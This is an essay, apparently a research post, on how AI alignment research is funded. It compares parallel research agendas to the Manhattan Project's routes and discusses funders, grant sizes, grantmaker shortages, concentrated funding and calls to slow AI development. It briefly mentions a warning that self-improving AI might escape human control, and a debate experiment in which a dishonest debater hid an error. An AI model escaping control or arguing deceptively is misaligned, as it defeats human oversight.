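Agendas that make no claim about present models cannot fail a test on them, so this kind of elimination does not work for theoretical agendas. Experiments with people can sometimes test these agendas instead. Researchers who tried an early version of debate with human debaters and judges found that a dishonest debater could hide an error among many hard pieces of an argument, a flaw that Google DeepMind's team later set out to remedy. An official could not have found that flaw, but could ask what objection would defeat a proposal and whether anyone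 outside the team had tried to raise it.

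## Is there money to spare, and who could move it between agendas?

Partial measures can eliminate some agendas, but a funder has to keep paying for the rest. That takes enough money to fund agendas that will probably prove unnecessary, even through their most expensive stage. Groves had enough to build three full-scale enrichment plants alongside the Hanford reactors.

Suppose that each of five agendas costs $10 million to explore and $500 million to turn into a working system. A funder with $1 billion could explore all five, but the remaining $950 million would take only one to full scale. The funder could therefore hedge during exploration but would then have to bet on one agenda.

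### What the expensive stage needs

Early alignment research costs very little by these standards. The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects on open-weight models, which anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the Alignment Project typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) repeats the story of a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a student side project. The project, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first cohort and has grown to several cohorts of about 100 each year.

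Full-scale work needs a great deal of computing power, access to the newest models and, for some agendas, a company willing to sell a slower or weaker product. OpenAI says independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and significant compute, and it treats that work as AI companies' job. Even Resolution, a new nonprofit and the best-funded outside group, says in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will do "no large training runs", though it will buy AI reasoning and run small and medium-sized experiments.

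Scientist AI shows the gap between the two stages. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, has an Alignment Project grant to work on two parts of the design. One tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. In the other, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. A grant of the usual size can pay for that research, but not for training a complete system from scratch to rival the companies' agents.

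Grants also can't easily cover what Dung and Mai call the safety tax. If a company earns $50 billion a year and a safer training method makes its product worse by enough to lose 5 percent of that, the loss is $2.5 billion a year, more than any philanthropy now spends on AI safety. The company would have to accept the loss, or a government would have to make all its competitors accept it too. For some agendas, then, the money for the expensive stage has to come from the companies themselves.

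### Who is paying now

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 percent of applications. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000.

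The reviewers first scored each proposal separately for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. None of these criteria covered whether two proposals would fail for the same reason, though a moderation board assessed the full proposals and may have corrected for that. The funded projects do vary in subject. Besides Scientist AI, the fund supports economists designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

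UK AISI said at the time that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but they did not. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute also tests companies' models before release, and the announcement does not divide the sum between testing and alignment research.

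Much more money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The money covers more than alignment. For example, $68 million over three years goes to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Redwood Research, which pioneered the control agenda, gets more than $70 million over two years.

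Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate. Pirate Wires (2026), a news site, reported the grant in July, a month after the nonprofit was set up. The grant funds parallel approaches inside one organisation. Resolution's launch announcement described a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and said that success in any one would give more confidence that a superintelligent system would be safe.

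The grant also comes in stages, with $108 million firm and $52 million conditional. The RAND economists Klein and Meckling recommended something like this in 1958. In Lenfle's summary, they contrasted a "Mr. Optimizer", who looks for the best design at the outset, with a "Mr. Skeptic", who commits money step by step and reviews what he has learned before each step. But Resolution's conditional money depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, so it could qualify by growing on schedule even if its research was going badly. Theoretical research is hard to score, so this may be the only condition the two sides could write down.

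Larger sums may follow. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. By one estimate, its founders, staff and early investors have pledged or plan to give away $100 billion to $200 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

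Little of this is certain to reach alignment research. Berger's figure covers all philanthropy, and the Anthropic founders' pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic was preparing in October to set aside 5 percent of its shares, worth about $48 billion at its May valuation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026). That money is meant to address AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs, and might include direct payments to the people affected.

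### Is money the scarce input?

Grantmakers say they are short of staff. In March 2026, Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, made a low-confidence, 20-minute estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time investigating and recommending AI safety grants. With more than $1 billion to give this year, each of them would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get turned down, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them.

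Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote two months later in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. He expected a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year. In its September update, Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main constraint.

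All three statements come from one organisation or someone who had just left it, and all three encourage readers to apply for jobs. Commenters on Muehlhauser's post were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander named five groups that could each use another $10 million, and asked why a funder with idle money did not give it to them. Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions using common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it does harm, the fund ought to stop.

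Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other funders, so as not to depend on Coefficient Giving. It may also have a gap because it could use more money well, but not as well as other grantees, or because it is waiting in a queue. Only the third reason reflects a shortage of grantmakers. The first reflects a shortage of other funders, and the second reflects the funder's high standards.

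Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that AI safety had about 28 workers per grantmaker, based on an extrapolated 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers. Since many of those workers are employed by companies or governments and need no grants, Abramovitch thought the grantmakers' load looked manageable and that some of them might do more good as researchers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the comparison should instead use the number of people who could work on safety if someone funded them. Nobody has counted those people, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether there are enough grantmakers. Both agree that a great deal of money is waiting for good uses.

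The Alignment Project had the opposite problem: good proposals were short of money. OpenAI explained that its £5.6 million would not create a new selection process, but would let the fund support more already-vetted projects in that round. UK AISI does not name Coefficient Giving among the fund's backers. If $20 million was unspent in the United States for lack of someone to assess proposals, while expert reviewers in Britain had assessed proposals they could not fund, a manager overseeing both funds would have noticed. The unfunded proposals may, however, have been below Coefficient Giving's standard.

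The shortage of staff also affects which agendas get money. Grantmakers can wait for applications, or they can create projects by finding a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder. Creating projects takes far more time per dollar, and Muehlhauser's team closed an open call for AI governance proposals to make time for it. By Dasgupta and Maskin's argument about competing researchers, this could improve variety. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, looks for founders in this way to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". But a funder who looks for gaps may find only the ones it can already imagine. For example, the S-1 leaders would not have put thermal diffusion on any list they drew up in May 1942.

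Researchers may be scarcer than money or people who could move it between agendas. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution will pay well above universities and nonprofits but will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. If a new organisation hires from existing teams, it adds one route but weakens others, so the hedge grows by less than the budget does.

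### When the money has one source

Hazell calls Coefficient Giving the largest AI safety funder "by a wide margin". It is initially Resolution's only funder, and where several funders share a grantee, it is usually one of them. For example, the research group FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving first among the principal supporters. Almost all of the five groups on Alexander's list have also received money from Coefficient Giving. Its own money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

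Research agendas that would fail for unrelated reasons can still lose their funding together. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major funder, have much of their wealth in AI. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies plainly do. If so, Claude's estimate implies about a one in ten chance that most of the field's funders have to cut back at the same time, however varied the research they support.

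Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less if AI stalled. That is partly right, since a crash would probably give alignment research more time, so funding would fall when it was less urgently needed. But research groups that take years to build can break up in weeks, and if AI progress resumed after a two-year slump, the field would have to start again with fewer people. A funder could guard against this cheaply by giving grantees several years' money in advance or by selling some AI shares now.

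New money from Anthropic's staff would add to the concentration of funding, and some people in the field worry that it will favour Anthropic. A donor whose wealth depends on sales of Claude has no obvious reason to oppose interpretability or better feedback training, which improve the product, whereas Scientist AI is meant to replace such products. Nobody has shown that donors would act on this financial interest, but the agendas most different from current practice would suffer if they did.

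### One coordinator or many judges

Lenfle concludes from the Manhattan Project that parallel approaches can't be run well without a powerful management structure over the whole effort. Someone has to define the routes, understand how they relate, follow their progress, and be able to stop, keep, combine or add routes and move people between them. Groves and Oppenheimer could do this because they were among the few who saw the whole project and the government backed them fully.

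Nobody in alignment has all these powers.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop or add | Can they combine methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and the Military Policy Committee | Every route in the programme | Any of them | Yes, as with the uranium plants |
| Coefficient Giving | Its grantees' plans and private reports | Its own grants, and new groups it helps to found | No |
| The Alignment Project | Proposals that researchers send in | Projects in its own rounds | No |
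| An AI company | Its own research, and what others publish | Its own research | Yes, in its own models |
| Small funders | What applicants tell them | Small grants, often to groups with other support | No |

Funders can see across organisations but have no AI model in which to combine the results. AI companies do, but they see only part of the research outside and cannot move a rival's researchers. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, calls the field "a chaotic mix of researchers, wonks, and founders" and says grantmakers are in a unique position to see the big picture. Even a simple map of the field takes effort. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg had to use the public project lists of four fellowships to work out which agendas the field was training new researchers for in December 2026.

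A coordinator could end this kind of ignorance. It could notice when five agendas depended on one assumption, pay for an experiment to test it, and send vetted proposals to whoever had money. It could also move people, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos in 1944. Lenfle emphasizes how freely people and knowledge moved within the laboratory. A weekly meeting open to all its scientific staff let everyone see how their work fitted the rest. Groves accepted the meeting mainly because it kept up morale and a sense of shared responsibility. Resolution wants similar contact between teams from different research areas, on a smaller scale, and its grant includes a small budget to pass on to outsiders.

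However, Groves could compare his routes in grams per day. A coordinator in alignment would have to rank agendas on opinion, and any mistake would affect the whole field. Opinions also differ widely. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an independent grantmaker, regards unaligned superintelligence as close to certain catastrophe and puts the existential risk from AI's other dangers somewhere in the low tens of percent. It therefore supports only work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence. By that standard, much of what the companies call alignment research would get no funding. Another funder could reasonably give that research most of the budget, and if either funder ran the field, the other's agendas would disappear.

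Having several independent judges gives a good idea more chances of being funded. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 40 percent of good proposals and wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad ones. One judge would fund 60 percent of good proposals, while three independent judges, any of whom can fund a proposal alone, would fund 94 percent. The share of bad proposals funded would also rise, from 20 percent to 49 percent. That is a good trade for a $100,000 experiment, but it may not be for a $160 million organisation, and for a full-scale training run it would waste scarce resources. This suggests using many judges for early research, and fewer judges with more scrutiny for the expensive stage.

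The Manhattan Project gives some support to this division. Groves could add thermal diffusion in 1944 because the Navy had kept funding Abelson's work on it. A perfectly centralised effort might have ended that work in 1942 to free scarce uranium hexafluoride for the favoured routes.

The current funders could share more information without a single manager. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why each applicant still had a funding gap. The fund could then concentrate on groups that were still waiting for a decision. It would have to avoid adopting Coefficient Giving's opinions, since a second funder that always agrees with the first adds no independent judgment. Big funders do make big mistakes. For example, another commenter called Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

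### Can the deadline move?

The Manhattan Project paid for parallel routes because it was short of time. Lenfle thinks that with more time, the managers would probably have invested in fundamental research first, and the bomb would have taken years longer.

Many funders of alignment research think time is short again. Coefficient Giving's update says transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, though its writer is uncertain and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer to arrive. The organisation hedges on dates as well as agendas, with one team planning for AI that arrives within a few years and the others organised by theme. Muehlhauser wrote in May that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over AI research and development entirely in the next year or two. Resolution also thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away.

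These dates explain the speed of recent grants. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, had approval for $10 million to start an institute 12 days after first speaking to Coefficient Giving. A typical grant there now needs approval from one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same money in two years. By that reasoning, the large donations expected from AI fortunes could come too late for agendas that nobody has started yet.

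In 1942 the deadline seemed to come from Germany, and Conant could only hurry. In AI, the companies building the systems set the pace and could slow down, and several of them also fund alignment research. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over the danger of human extinction, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower growth in the abilities of the most advanced models and warning that AI that improves itself might escape human control. 凤凰网 notes that the company meanwhile kept building stronger models and preparing to sell shares. In October, Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's public pension funds, asked Anthropic to show the same caution about its public offering.

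More time would help a portfolio in ways that more money cannot. Take three agendas that each have a 30 percent chance of working and need three years to try. If three years remain, the funder must start all three at once, for a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If six years remain, the funder can start two and hold the third until their results are in. About half the time, one of the first two works and the funder doesn't have to pay for the third. If both fail but teach enough to raise the third agenda's chance to 40 percent, the overall chance of success is 71 percent. The gain is modest because all three agendas could already finish within three years. A theoretical programme that needs five years has no chance with three, whatever its budget, and only a slowdown would give it one. Extra time also lets researchers test an assumption that several agendas share, and start on something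 else if it is false.

One argument against slowing is that a company's rivals might not slow down. A company that slowed alone would lose customers and influence to them, and would have little say over how safe their systems were. Another argument is that continued development helps safety research. OpenAI maintains that increasing abilities gradually, while strengthening safeguards, reveals problems early and shows what works in practice. Resolution's whole plan relies on AI systems that have only recently become able to make real progress on theory. If development had stopped two years ago, its researchers would have had more time but much weaker tools. This is a better argument against an early slowdown than against one now, when the tools exist and the question is how long people have to use them.

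A slowdown in AI would also cost alignment's funders money. Anthropic employees have told people in the field that it would bring down the whole economy. Even if that is exaggerated, the shares behind many of the expected donations would lose value. A funder who wants both more time and more research would do well to set aside the research money before a slowdown.
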